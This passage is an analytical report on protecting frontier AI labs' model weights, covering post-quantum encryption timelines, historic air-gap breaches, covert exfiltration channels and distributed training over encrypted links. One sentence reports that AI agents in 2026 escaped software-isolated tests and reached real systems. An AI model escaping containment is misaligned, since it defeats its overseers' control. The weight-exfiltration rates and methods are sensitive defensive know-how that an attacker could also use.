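The NSA can grant exceptions to the dates for national security systems. The executive order also requires the agency to report to the president on those systems within 180 days, by 19 December 2026, and every year after that. The order also starts work on a rule that would require certain federal contractors to comply with post-quantum standards by the end of 2030. AI companies that sell to the government may have to follow that rule.

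The order's sequence makes sense for recorded traffic. An attacker with a future quantum computer can use a recording to recover an old key, but can't impersonate an encryptor in a conversation that has ended. Key agreement is therefore more urgent than most signatures. Firmware signatures are an exception, because manufacturers often build the method for checking them permanently into a chip.

A gradual migration also protects traffic better than it protects identity. In an NSA presentation, *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*, Stern (2026) points out that upgrading 99% of devices protects about 98% of communications, since both ends need the upgrade (0.99² ≈ 0.98). But if even 1% of devices on a large network keep the old identity certificates, an attacker could pose as one of them to any other device.

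In 2026, CSfC customers still had to wait for some of what they needed to resist quantum attacks. The certificate annex from March made quantum-resistant algorithms an objective, not a requirement. Stern said that the NSA would rewrite all its requirements for commercial products by the end of the year, though at first some would call for quantum resistance only in software updates. The Pentagon planned to set up a quantum-resistant root authority for its certificates in 2027.

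Much less is public about Type 1 equipment. NSA requires it to follow separate modernisation rules, so the CNSA 2.0 dates don't show how many HAIPE encryptors agencies have upgraded. The Department of War's strategy sets targets of 2030 for high-impact systems and 2031 for the rest, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*. In the meantime, an agency can protect some HAIPE links with pre-placed keys.

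### How long an AI laboratory's secrets last

Many of the secrets sent over a laboratory's links may lose their value before a quantum computer can decrypt them. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best openly downloadable models were about four months behind the best models overall. If a rival can soon download an equally good model, it gains little by decrypting the old one in 2035.

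The table applies Mosca's inequality to four kinds of material, counting from the end of 2026 and assuming a five-year migration. The secrecy periods are illustrative, except for the four-month figure. The United States usually declassifies documents automatically after 25 years, though some stay secret for much longer.

| Material | Years of secrecy | A recording made now is safe if no attack exists before | All traffic is safe if no attack exists before |
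|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, for competition only | 0.33 | April 2027 | April 2032 |
| Research methods | 5 | End of 2031 | End of 2036 |
| Classified training data | 25 | End of 2051 | End of 2056 |
| Private user conversations | 50 | End of 2076 | End of 2081 |

For weights, almost all the risk is that the laboratory won't finish the migration before an attack exists. Old recordings hardly matter for weights, but they are the main problem for user conversations.

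The four-month figure may understate how long weights stay sensitive. It is an industry average, and a secret model could be much further ahead of public ones. Old weights could also help an attacker find weaknesses in a newer model built from them. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, so weights trained on classified documents may need protection for as long as the documents do.

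The useful life of a research method is harder to estimate. Competitors often rediscover an idea or hire someone who knows it, which suggests a short life. But a method that nobody else finds can improve every later model. The draft SL5 design keeps the weights inside their enclaves and sends research code over the encrypted link, so an opponent who records that link would collect the code, which may stay valuable longer than the weights.

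### Stolen drives

An air-gapped site has no outside link, so an adversary can't record its traffic today and decrypt it later with a quantum computer. This is one of the clearest advantages of isolation for information that must stay secret for decades.

A thief can still steal an encrypted drive on its way to the site and keep it. If the drive uses AES-256 with a random key that travelled separately under guard, a future quantum computer won't help the thief much. Some systems instead encrypt the drive's key with the recipient's RSA or elliptic-curve public key and store the result on the same drive. The thief could then recover the key once someone can break the public-key encryption. Couriers should notice a missing drive, but a laboratory may never learn that someone copied the traffic on its line or the contents of a drive.

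### Playing the part of the quantum computer

A laboratory can test what a quantum computer would expose without having one. It would record the encrypted traffic on a test link for a day, then extract from the encryptors the secret numbers used in their Diffie–Hellman or elliptic-curve exchanges, which a quantum computer would recover using Shor's method. A separate team would try to decrypt the recording with those numbers. If the team succeeds, the pre-placed secret or ML-KEM isn't protecting the traffic, even if the settings show it as enabled. The test should also cover the lines that deliver keys and the files that travel with the laboratory's drives.

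The most useful hardware figure for estimating when a quantum computer could decrypt recorded traffic would be the number of Toffoli gates it can complete on logical qubits before an error spoils the result. Breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve takes 70 to 90 million of these gates, so a machine that completed a million would be a much stronger warning than one with 10,000 unreliable qubits.

The government could settle part of the question about ordinary computers by publishing which algorithms the AI companies' discoveries affect, once operators have had time to replace them. It could also declassify one confirmed case of harvesting, with the date and the type of line. Until then, a laboratory can't know whether anyone is recording its traffic, but it can decide how long each kind of data has to stay secret and keep the data that needs the longest secrecy off links that still use the older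 key exchanges.

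## How have isolated networks been breached?

Attackers have usually breached isolated networks through removable drives carried in by staff, most of whom didn't know what was on them. Encrypting traffic at the network boundary would not have stopped any of the best-documented breaches, because the attackers didn't need to read or alter traffic on an outside line.

### The 2008 infection of US military networks

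In October 2008, NSA analysts noticed a program inside SIPRNet that was trying to send signals to its creator. William Lynn, then the deputy secretary of defense, wrote in *Defending a New Domain* (2010) that the breach began when someone put an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. He blamed a foreign intelligence agency.

The program, agent.btz, was a worm that copied itself onto every thumb drive used in an infected computer, and each drive could then infect the next computer. For *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, Nakashima (2011) interviewed about two dozen officials and others who knew of the operation, and reported that the worm also reached JWICS. The people interviewed thought someone had probably used a drive at an internet café in Afghanistan and then plugged it into a classified computer. Investigators collected thousands of drives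 but never identified the first one, so Lynn's story of a single laptop is less certain than it sounds.

The worm was not advanced. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) reported that it was a variant of one that Symantec had rated a very low risk, and quoted an officer who wasn't sure a foreign government had sent it. Even so, the military took nearly 14 months to remove it. The general in charge of US Strategic Command asked how many computers were on the network and still had no answer more than a month later.

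SIPRNet's encryptors gave no protection, because the drives were plugged directly into computers on the red side. The network's separation from the internet did help afterwards. The worm needed instructions from an outside server before it could steal anything, and SIPRNet had very few connections through which to reach one. According to Nakashima, officials found no evidence that the worm had reached a server or that any secret documents had got out. The NSA also answered the worm's requests for instructions with an order to shut down.

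### Stuxnet

Isolation did not prevent Stuxnet from sabotaging Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes how the program altered the small industrial computers controlling machinery and hid the changes from the operators. Stuxnet destroyed an estimated 1,000 centrifuges, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation*. Most outside observers attribute it to the United States and Israel.

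The earliest version of Stuxnet researchers have analysed was in circulation by November 2007. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that it was designed to close valves in the plant. It spread only through project files for the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial equipment. When an engineer plugged a drive into an infected computer, Stuxnet added itself to any such files on the drive, and the engineer then carried it to the next computer. Later versions spread more aggressively.

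How Stuxnet first entered Natanz is less clear. The Dutch newspaper Volkskrant reported that Dutch intelligence recruited an engineer, Erik van Sabben, in 2005 and that he installed equipment containing the program in 2007 (Aksunger, 2024, *Dutch National Sabotaged Nuclear Facility in Iran*). Five years before the Volkskrant report, two journalists had reported that a Dutch-run agent released the program, but they believed he was Iranian (Iran International, *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program*). A researcher at Erasmus University Rotterdam cautioned that nobody can say with certainty that the Dutch service took an active part.

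Stuxnet did its damage without needing to send data out. A laboratory that limits outgoing data, as the draft SL5 standard proposes, would still be exposed to a program that secretly corrupted a training run. Stuxnet's makers also signed some of its components with certificates apparently stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, so Windows accepted those components as genuine. The draft standard's rule that only signed code may run beside the weights therefore depends on keeping the signing keys safe.

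### GoldenJackal

In 2024 the Slovak security company ESET described a spying group called GoldenJackal, which had attacked isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019. The attackers first infected a computer connected to the internet. When someone plugged a USB drive into that computer, malicious software copied itself onto the drive, probably disguised as a folder so that the user would open it on an isolated computer. Once running there, the software wrote a description of the isolated computer onto the drive.

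When the drive returned to the connected computer, the attackers received the description and could send back further programs. These ran when the drive was next plugged into the isolated computer, without anyone opening them. The attackers relied on embassy staff to carry the drive for every exchange. If an employee made one round trip a day, the attackers had to wait until the next day to see what a new command had done, instead of the seconds it would have taken on a connected network.

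One of the 2019 tools looked for recent office documents, and also for certificates, key files and VPN settings. A thief who finds any of the last three on an isolated computer may be able to use it to attack an encrypted network elsewhere.

GoldenJackal used a second set of tools against a government body in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024. ESET presents both sets as designed for air-gapped systems, but the evidence is stronger for the set used against the embassy. ESET says one of the later tools, which spread programs on USB drives, could reach isolated computers but wasn't specifically built to. ESET never found out how the group first got in, and it didn't recover the component that must have copied files from the isolated computers onto the drives.

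Attackers still use this method. In February 2026, the security company Zscaler described a campaign, discovered in December 2025, in which a North Korean group used removable drives to pass commands and files to isolated computers.

### Seventeen sets of tools

ESET (2021) compared all 17 publicly known sets of malware built to cross an air gap. All used USB drives, ran on Windows and carried out some form of spying. More than three-quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on the Windows feature that starts a program when a drive is inserted. About half could only send data out, so their makers couldn't send new instructions after release.

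A few of the 17 used no internet-connected computer. In those cases, all the evidence suggested that someone on site prepared the drive, ran the program and took the stolen files away.

Because the methods are so similar, a few defences would block many of them. ESET (2021) recommends removing USB ports where possible, cleaning drives before they enter the isolated network, and preventing programs from running directly from a drive. Encrypting the drives would not help much, because once an employee unlocks a drive to use it, malicious software on the computer can read and write to it too. An isolated site that receives its data through a one-way link or on checked discs avoids most of the problem, though the files may still be harmful.

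In incidents in 2026, AI agents got out of supposedly isolated tests and reached real systems. Those tests relied on software for isolation rather than an air gap, so the incidents show the weakness of software isolation, not of air gaps.

### Heat, sound, light and radio

Researchers have also got data out of isolated computers without a removable drive. *Jumping Air Gaps* (Schneier, 2018) lists experiments by Mordechai Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University that used fan noise, changes in temperature and the blinking light of a hard disk. In each, a program on the isolated computer varies something a nearby device can detect. For example, it might run the fan faster for a 1 and slower for a 0.

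The rates differ greatly. The first four rows of this table come from Guri's group, and the last comes from *NoiseHopper*, which used radio emissions from a computer's power supply. The model is the 2-terabyte one from earlier examples.

| Signal | Range | Highest rate | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Time to leak the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 40 centimetres | 8 bits per hour | 32 hours | 230 million years |
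| Fan noise | 8 metres | 900 bits per hour | 17 minutes | 2 million years |
| Magnetic field | 1.5 metres | 40 bits per second | 6 seconds | 12,700 years |
| Hard disk light | Line of sight, with a light sensor | 4,000 bits per second | Under 0.1 seconds | 127 years |
| Radio | 5.5 metres | 100,000 bits per second | Under 0.01 seconds | 5 years |

All but the fastest of these channels are too slow for stealing a frontier model, but even the slowest can leak a key over a weekend. Two kinds of key need particular care at an isolated site. The key to the encrypted drives that couriers carry would let a thief read any drive they had copied, and a signing key would let an attacker approve malicious software that the site would then accept.

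The radio result is a partial exception for weights, because a thief who needed only a tenth of the model could steal it in six months. Ten non-interfering transmitters would reach 1 megabit per second, equal to the outgoing cap in the earlier SL5 example. A laboratory with thousands of servers in a hall should therefore keep unapproved receivers out of the building as well as limit its official connections.

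These are the best rates from controlled experiments, and a noisy data centre would probably reduce most of them. The attacker also has to get a program onto the isolated computer and a receiver close to it. Anyone who can do both may find it easier to walk out with a drive. ESET found no confirmed real attack that used such a channel, and advises defenders to deal with USB drives first.

### People who were allowed in

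Some of the largest known losses from classified networks involved no malicious software. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, used the access her job gave her to copy hundreds of thousands of documents from SIPRNet, which she gave to WikiLeaks. She later told a military court that she had burned files onto discs and taken them back to her quarters. The Pentagon had banned thumb drives in November 2008 because of agent.btz, but as emptywheel's *Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks* points out, people could still take data out on removable media.

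Jack Teixeira, an IT specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance, needed even less equipment. In 2022 he began posting classified intelligence to friends on Discord, an online chat service, first by typing it out and later by photographing printed pages. Supervisors had warned him about his interest in intelligence that his job didn't require, but he kept his access. The Air Force inspector general found that his unit had no controls for monitoring what people printed. In November 2024 a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

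As with Walker's ring, neither encryption nor a strict air gap could have stopped them. Limiting how much one person could open, copy or print, and acting on the warnings, might have worked.

Size once gave model weights some protection against this kind of theft. Manning's archive of diplomatic cables took up less than 2 gigabytes, while a 2-terabyte model would fill about 2,900 CDs. But a fingernail-sized memory card can now hold the whole model, so a laboratory has to control the ports and the people who enter the room.

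Research ideas are even harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways a laboratory could lose the methods behind its models, including careless conversations, conference talks and a glimpse of a screen. The experts they consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. These ratings are judgements rather than counts of thefts, but they are consistent with the cases of Manning and Teixeira.

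Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the part of an idea that their work requires. Suppose each person who knows an idea has a probability *p* of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. If *n* people know it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at an illustrative 0.1%, the chance is 63% for an idea that 1,000 people know and about 5% for one that 50 people know. A smaller group helps equally whether the laboratory uses encryptors or an air gap, but researchers then can't freely discuss problems with colleagues who might solve them.

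### What a gap still does

Defenders of isolation can still argue that the gap made these attacks harder. Agent.btz got into SIPRNet but apparently extracted no data. GoldenJackal had to wait for someone to carry a drive across the gap. If the Volkskrant account is right, the attack on Natanz required a recruit who worked for two years before installing anything, and he could have been caught.

These obstacles exclude most attackers. ESET calls breaching an air-gapped network "much more resource-intensive" than breaching a connected one, and says only the sophisticated, usually state-backed groups known as advanced persistent threats have built tools for it. The benefit is large for a hospital or a power company, but smaller for a laboratory aiming at SL5, whose assumed opponent is a major state.

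Even against such an opponent, delay and physical risk are useful. A hacker can work safely from home, but police can arrest and question a person sent to the site, so an intelligence service may hesitate to send one. But the delay helps little if nobody uses it to look for intruders. Lynn said at the Council on Foreign Relations that before 2008 the Pentagon "did not think our classified networks could be penetrated". An operator who believes that may watch the network less closely and leave its software out of date.

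### Breaches that nobody has found

The public record probably misses many breaches. Security companies learn much of what they know from products that report suspicious files over the internet, which isolated computers can't do. ESET calls this a significant blind spot. Discovery can take years. According to SecurityWeek, researchers dated one tool for crossing air gaps to 2005, but nobody described it publicly until 2014. The tools GoldenJackal used against an embassy in 2019 remained unknown to the public for five years.

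Three of the 17 toolsets in ESET's review are known only from the Vault 7 files, leaked documents that WikiLeaks published. The files describe the three as operating between 2013 and 2016, yet ESET had never found a sample of any of them. If researchers normally found half of such toolsets, they would have a one in eight chance of missing all three. This suggests that researchers miss more than half, though three toolsets from one leak are too few for a firm estimate.

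The record is also biased against isolation, because attacks that an air gap stops or deters usually go unreported. We don't know how many isolated networks exist, so 17 sets of tools in 15 years could be a high rate of failure or a very low one. Comparing that number with known failures of encryptors would also be misleading, because secret decryption leaves no trace.

Governments could start by measuring how often their inspectors detect intrusions. A separate team would hide harmless test programs on a sample of isolated and encrypted networks without telling the inspectors. Suppose the inspectors found 12 of 20 test programs on the isolated networks, along with three real intrusions. Their success rate would be 60%, which suggests about five real intrusions in total. Real attackers may hide their programs better than the test team, so the true number could be higher.

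The government would then need to publish how many networks of each kind there were and how long they had operated, so that outsiders could compare intrusions per network per year. It should also compare networks that hold similar secrets, because states will try hardest to breach the most valuable networks, which their owners often isolate.

An organisation could make a more direct comparison by extending the trial suggested earlier, in which insiders at a connected site and an isolated one act as spies. Outside teams would also take part, using removable drives and network attacks to target a dummy model, research notes and keys. The organisers would also check whether either team could have damaged the model.

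## Can frontier training run over encrypted links or behind a gap?

Classified networks such as SIPRNet and JWICS mostly carry messages, files and video between people at many sites. A single 10-gigabit-per-second link can carry about 2,000 video calls at 5 megabits per second each. The chips used in frontier training exchange far more data. In Microsoft's newest AI data centres, called Fairwater, chips communicate with one another at 800 gigabits per second, 80 times the speed of that link. One site can hold hundreds of thousands of these chips, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025).

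Most training traffic stays inside the data centre. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that older security standards focus on data entering and leaving a data centre, while training moves extremely high volumes within it. An air gap around one site therefore doesn't slow the chips. Security and speed start to conflict when a laboratory spreads one training run over several sites.

### What the chips exchange

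At each training step, groups of chips run copies of the model on different batches of text, and each group calculates a gradient, which has one number for each parameter showing how that parameter should change. The groups average their gradients and apply the same update, so their copies stay identical. If two groups are in different cities, a gradient as large as the model has to cross the link between them in each direction at every step.

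Chips within a group communicate even more often, because they split individual layers of the model and exchange partial results hundreds of times per step. Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are about 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. Light takes at least 5.6 milliseconds to travel that far through fibre, so 400 consecutive exchanges between them would add more than two seconds to a step, whatever the link's bandwidth. Engineers normally keep this work inside one building, and Microsoft built Fairwater on two storeys to shorten the cables.

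### Links between training sites

Microsoft says in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that large training jobs are quickly outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. It has built a separate long-distance network for AI and added more than 120,000 miles of fibre in a year, some of it new and some of it older cable the company already owned.

Microsoft hasn't disclosed the bandwidth between its Fairwater sites. In *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, outside analysts Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025) estimate the planned bandwidth at over 300 terabits per second, with room to grow beyond 10 petabits (10,000 terabits) per second.

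Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025) describes plans to extend AI clusters across several data centres. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives the capacity between two regions of the Prometheus cluster as 16 to 48 petabits per second.

These figures are capacities, and one training run may need much less. A trillion-parameter model with gradients of two bytes per parameter sends 16 terabits per step. If a step takes 20 seconds, the average is 0.8 terabits per second. The extra capacity lets a gradient arrive almost at once, so that expensive chips aren't idle, and leaves room for other jobs.

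### How fast encryptors are

General Dynamics' fastest HAIPE encryptor handles 10 gigabits per second in each direction, according to the company's *TACLANE-10G (KG-175X) Encryptor*. Smaller models are slower. Viasat's *KG-255X HAIPE and EDE-CIS Encryptor* lists an "aggregate" speed of 2 gigabits per second, which probably means 1 gigabit per second each way.

Type 1 encryptors that work on Ethernet frames are faster than those that work on internet packets. They suit a dedicated fibre between two sites, because no router has to read an internet address. Viasat's *KG-142 Ethernet Data Encryptor (EDE-CIS)* describes an NSA-certified device that encrypts 100 gigabits per second each way, for information up to Top Secret and compartmented intelligence. Viasat calls it the only fielded device of its kind at that speed.

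General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE E-Series High Speed Encryption Solutions* lists a possible successor, a 400-gigabit-per-second module, and a chassis that holds two of them for 800 gigabits per second each way. The page doesn't list the module as NSA-certified. When the company announced certification of the 10-gigabit version in *TACLANE ES-10 High Speed Ethernet Encryptor KG185A* (2023), it said only that the faster ones would "soon follow". The fastest speed with clear public evidence of certification is therefore 100 gigabits per second.

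Commercial encryption equipment is far faster than certified equipment. Cisco sells a router for links between AI data centres with 51.2 terabits per second of capacity and built-in MACsec encryption. If half its ports face the site and half face the long-distance line, it can encrypt about 25.6 terabits per second. Cisco (2025) says the router encrypts at full line speed and uses algorithms that resist quantum attack. To encrypt a 300-terabit-per-second link, a laboratory would need about 12 of these routers at each end, or about 3,000 of Viasat's certified devices.

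The router's encryption runs on the same device as a large amount of routing software, which gives an attacker more code to search for mistakes. A laboratory following the NSA's two-layer design would also have to check whether the NSA lists the router, and find an equally fast second product from another supplier.

### Waiting for the link

The table shows how long one 16-terabit update takes to send. It assumes that two sites send each other updates at the same time, each training step takes 20 seconds, and all the chips stop during the exchange.

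| Speed each way | Time per exchange | Share of time lost, exchanging every step | Share of time lost, exchanging every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 99.9% | 62% |
| 2 gigabits | 2.2 hours | 99.8% | 44% |
| 10 gigabits | 27 minutes | 99% | 14% |
| 100 gigabits | 160 seconds | 89% | 1.6% |
| 800 gigabits | 20 seconds | 50% | 0.2% |
| 25.6 terabits | 0.6 seconds | 3% | Under 0.01% |

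Ordinary training, in which sites exchange updates at every step, is impractical through a single Type 1 encryptor. Even the 800-gigabit chassis would leave the chips idle half the time. A laboratory could run many encryptors in parallel, but it would have to key, update and monitor all of them. Adding sites also increases the traffic each one sends. With an efficient method of averaging the updates, each site sends one and a half times as much data when there are four sites as when there are two.

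### Training with fewer exchanges

The last column of the table holds only if the sites can train separately for 500 steps without harming the model. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that this works for small models, using a method called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training).

Every site starts with the same parameters, θ. Site *i* trains alone for *H* steps and arrives at slightly different parameters, θᵢ. The *M* sites then calculate their average change,

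Δ = (1/*M*) Σ (θ − θᵢ),

and apply it with momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds:

*v* ← 0.9*v* + Δ, then θ ← θ − 0.7(Δ + 0.9*v*).

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and one site moves it to 0.90 while another moves it to 0.94. The decreases of 0.10 and 0.06 average 0.08, so simple averaging would give both sites 0.92. Momentum lowers the value further if previous rounds also lowered it. Both sites then continue from the new value.

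In DiLoCo's main experiment, eight copies of a 150-million-parameter model exchanged updates every 500 steps and reached a perplexity of 15.02. Ordinary training on the same amount of data, with an exchange at every step, reached 15.30. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. DiLoCo did worse as exchanges became rarer, with perplexity about 2.9% higher when copies exchanged updates every 1,000 steps than when they did so every 50.

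Later work has shrunk the exchanges and trained larger models. In 2025 Google researchers described a streaming version that sends the model's parts in turn while the chips keep training, and uses four bits for each number. At that precision, an update for a trillion-parameter model is half a terabyte. Sending it over 500 steps takes an average of 0.4 gigabits per second, which even a 1-gigabit HAIPE encryptor could handle.

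| Public test | Model size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 2023 | 150 million parameters | Slightly better than ordinary training on the same data |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Chips on three continents stayed busy 83% of the time |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 12 billion | Four US regions trained over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Roughly matched older models trained in one place |

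The evidence on quality is encouraging but thin at the top of this range. Google's team reported average benchmark accuracy of 64.1% for the decoupled method and 64.4% for ordinary training. The developers of Covenant-72B compared it with other organisations' models, which were trained on different data, so nobody knows how good it would have been if trained in one place. Zachary Charles and colleagues at Google found in 2025 that the loss in quality from adding more copies shrank as models grew. If that continues, frontier models might lose very little.

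But Covenant-72B has only 72 billion parameters, about a fourteenth of a trillion. It trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 5 × 10²³ calculations, about a thousandth of what Epoch AI estimated for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. Frontier laboratories may have private results at larger scales. Meta's petabit links suggest that at least one company doesn't want to depend on infrequent exchanges.

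### Fast enough to train, fast enough to steal

Low-communication training solves most of the speed problem for encryptors, but the link it needs is still fast enough to carry the whole model out. Suppose two sites exchange an update of size *U* every *T* seconds. The link has to run at *U*/*T* or faster. At that speed, a thief who wants a copy of size *W* needs

*t* = *W* ÷ (*U*/*T*) = *T* × *W*/*U*.

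With four bits per number, the update and a compressed copy of the model are each half a terabyte, so *W*/*U* is 1. Stealing the model therefore takes *T*, the time between two exchanges, which is 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours) in this example. To make the theft take 100 days, the laboratory would have to exchange updates only once every 100 days or make each update 864 times smaller than the stolen copy.

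Some newer methods shrink the updates by sending only the largest changes. If the sites sent 1% of the numbers and each took two bytes, including its position, an update would be 20 gigabytes. The thief would then need 25 intervals, or nearly three days. That is longer than 2.8 hours but far shorter than the months that the draft SL5 standard's cap on outgoing data is meant to provide.

Encryption doesn't remove this conflict, because an encryptor will accept both genuine updates and copies of the weights from an authorised computer. NIST similarly considers firewalls and virtual private networks often inadequate against internal threats and stolen credentials.

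Supporters of encryptors can reasonably reply that the encryptor delivers the weights only to the other approved site, which already has them. A malicious program that sent the weights over the fast link would achieve nothing unless someone also stole the key, broke into an encryptor or found a way to get the weights out of the far site.

A link fast enough for training does remove the protection that the model's size would give after one of those failures. An attacker who controls the encryptors needs weeks to copy the model over a capped link, and may be caught in that time, but can finish overnight on a training link. The attacker may not even need to send extra data, because a finished model equals its starting point plus all the updates. An eavesdropper who can decrypt every exchange could therefore rebuild the model from ordinary training traffic. The starting point may be easy to obtain,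 since laboratories usually create it from random numbers that a short seed determines.

A laboratory's decision to accept the link therefore depends on how much it trusts its encryptors, and the cap is for laboratories that don't want to trust them completely. No one has found a way to combine a tight cap with frequent full-sized updates.

### One site, linked sites or carried drives

A laboratory could train at one isolated site, join several sites with encryptors, or let several isolated sites exchange updates on encrypted drives.

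| | One isolated site | Sites joined by encryptors | Sites exchanging drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | No outside line to tap | A broken encryptor could release a copy within hours | A thief needs the drives and their keys |
| Sabotage | One disaster can stop everything | One hostile site can corrupt the shared model, and attackers can cut the line | One hostile site can corrupt the shared model, and drives may carry malware |
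| Speed | Full speed | Close to full speed at 100 gigabits per second, if rare exchanges work | Unproven for ordinary training |
| Power | One area has to supply it all | Several areas share the load | Several areas share the load |
| Staff access | Researchers live nearby or use a restricted connection | Researchers can work at any of the sites | Each site needs its own staff, and couriers as well |

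Training at one isolated site protects the weights best. Its main limit is electricity, though that limit may be less urgent than it sounds. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that one Fairwater building uses about 300 megawatts and holds more than 150,000 chips. They expect the Wisconsin campus to exceed 2 gigawatts when complete, enough for about a million chips at the same power per chip. A laboratory could surround such a campus with one fence and run cables between the buildings in guarded conduit. The draft SL5 standard confines each Weight Enclave to a "single physical facility", so it could matter a great deal whether a campus of several buildings counts as one.

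Power at that scale takes time to arrange. The same analysts reported in 2025 that the power lines for a 1.5-gigawatt expansion wouldn't be ready before mid-2027. A laboratory racing its competitors may prefer two half-sized sites now to one large site in two years. A single site also depends heavily on its local grid, particularly if its owner saves money on backup power. In Atlanta, Microsoft left out on-site generators and battery backup for the AI chips because the grid there is reliable.

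Repairs are also harder at an isolated site. NIST warns that at the scale of new AI data centres, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can set off a chain of faults that halts a training run of several weeks. An isolated site therefore needs many spare parts and enough cleared technicians to work around the clock without remote help from the manufacturer.

**Joined sites.** Linking sites through encryptors eases the power problem, and with two complete paths the sites would rarely lose contact. It also creates more opportunities for sabotage. An intruder who controls one site can choose updates that damage the shared model, and averaging won't reliably dilute them because the intruder can make the harmful changes larger. The other sites can reject unusually large updates, but a patient intruder could stay below the limit and spread the damage over many rounds.

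Carried drives have ample capacity. A computer that reads 5 gigabytes per second can load a 2-terabyte update in under seven minutes, so most of the delay comes from the journey and the checks. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* mentions daily exchanges by carried media as a speculative possibility for one kind of training. At 20 seconds per step, daily exchanges would be 4,320 steps apart, and DiLoCo had already lost some quality with exchanges 1,000 steps apart.

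The draft's example is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. It tolerates slow exchanges between sites better than ordinary training does. Most of the computing goes into generating answers, which can happen at any site with a fairly recent copy of the model. A million answers of 10,000 tokens each take up about 40 gigabytes as plain text, so they are much easier to move than gradients. But every site that generates answers still has to receive the new weights.

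A daily exchange in both directions over 90 days means 180 deliveries. RAND's 2024 limit on outgoing data would forbid this. A laboratory that accepts the risk should carry daily updates rather than complete copies of the model, so that one stolen drive gives a thief only a day of training. Updates have a fixed format, so an isolated computer can check that a drive holds exactly one trillion numbers within the expected range. This would catch most crude malware, but it can't detect numbers chosen to plant a hidden weakness.

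A single isolated campus, if it has enough power, is the best of these designs for a model that must stay secret from a major state. Joined sites are reasonable for a laboratory that mainly fears competitors and criminals. Carrying data on drives makes most sense for moving finished models and for reinforcement learning.

### Research access

Researchers need much less bandwidth than training does, because they send code and questions and receive text, charts and scores. If 1,000 people each use 1 megabit per second, one small HAIPE encryptor can carry all the traffic, and two layers of commercial encryption would also handle it easily. Long encrypted links are therefore much more practical for research access than for training, even if the laboratory keeps the weights at one site.

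Some research, however, requires access to the model's internal workings. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 16,384 two-byte numbers per token. Recording them all takes about 3.3 megabytes per token. At a cap of 1 megabit per second, sending one token's record out of the enclave would take 26 seconds, and sending the records for a 10,000-token document would take three days. Researchers who study these internal workings will have to run their analysis inside the enclave and send out only the conclusions.

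### Serving customers

A model behind an air gap can't serve the public, and serving the public takes too much outgoing bandwidth for a tight cap. If a million users each receive 50 tokens per second, at about four bytes per token, the answers total 1.6 gigabits per second. Someone who took over that whole channel could send out a half-terabyte copy of the model in about 42 minutes.

Customers can steal some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. NIST describes "distillation" attacks, in which someone asks a model a very large number of questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. Neither encryptors nor air gaps prevent this, since the attacker looks like any other customer, so a laboratory has to watch for suspicious patterns of use.

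Physically separating public service from training makes sense. After several people approve a release, a laboratory could carry the finished model out of the training site and put it in data centres with weaker protection. It could keep its strongest model at the training site for internal research. The public copy would be at greater risk, so this works only if the laboratory decides before release that it can accept losing that model.

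Governments can serve models to a smaller group of users entirely within a classified network. In 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory installed OpenAI models on its Venado supercomputer, which it moved to a classified network for nuclear weapons research and other national security work. Its users are already on that network, so the machine doesn't need a path to the public.

### What NIST's draft covers

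NIST's July 2026 draft on AI data centre security divides a data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, management and access. The access zone handles connections to outside networks, including user requests and transfers of training data. NIST expects this zone to face greater threats than its equivalent in a scientific supercomputer, because an AI data centre answers far more requests from outsiders.

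The draft makes only cautious claims about stronger separation. It says some high-security data centres can limit the speed of data entering and leaving through their gateways, which is the same idea as the SL5 bandwidth cap, but gives no figures. It mentions physical air gaps once, as something data centres "sometimes" need to keep training data clean and legally compliant, rather than to protect weights from spies.

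NIST lists training across several data centres as a separate threat, warning that attackers could intercept the traffic or place themselves between the sites. It also says that such connections require "exposing internal networks to public infrastructure", which is too strong as a general rule. Microsoft's dedicated fibre, NIST's own example, isn't shared with other customers, although the cables run through land and ducts that outsiders can reach. The chapter on solutions has no measure specifically for these links. NIST mentions end-to-end encryption elsewhere but doesn't specify a type of encryptor or a number of layers.

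These gaps partly reflect the draft's limited scope. It leaves buildings, power, cooling, suppliers and staff to a separate project, and it doesn't apply to national security systems. A laboratory can use the draft as a checklist of threats, but not to choose between encryptors and an air gap.

### What laboratories have disclosed

AI companies have said little about how they separate their own networks. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its model weights, but it didn't publish the limit. It called these controls preliminary and expected to tighten them until a thief would struggle to take a model before someone noticed.

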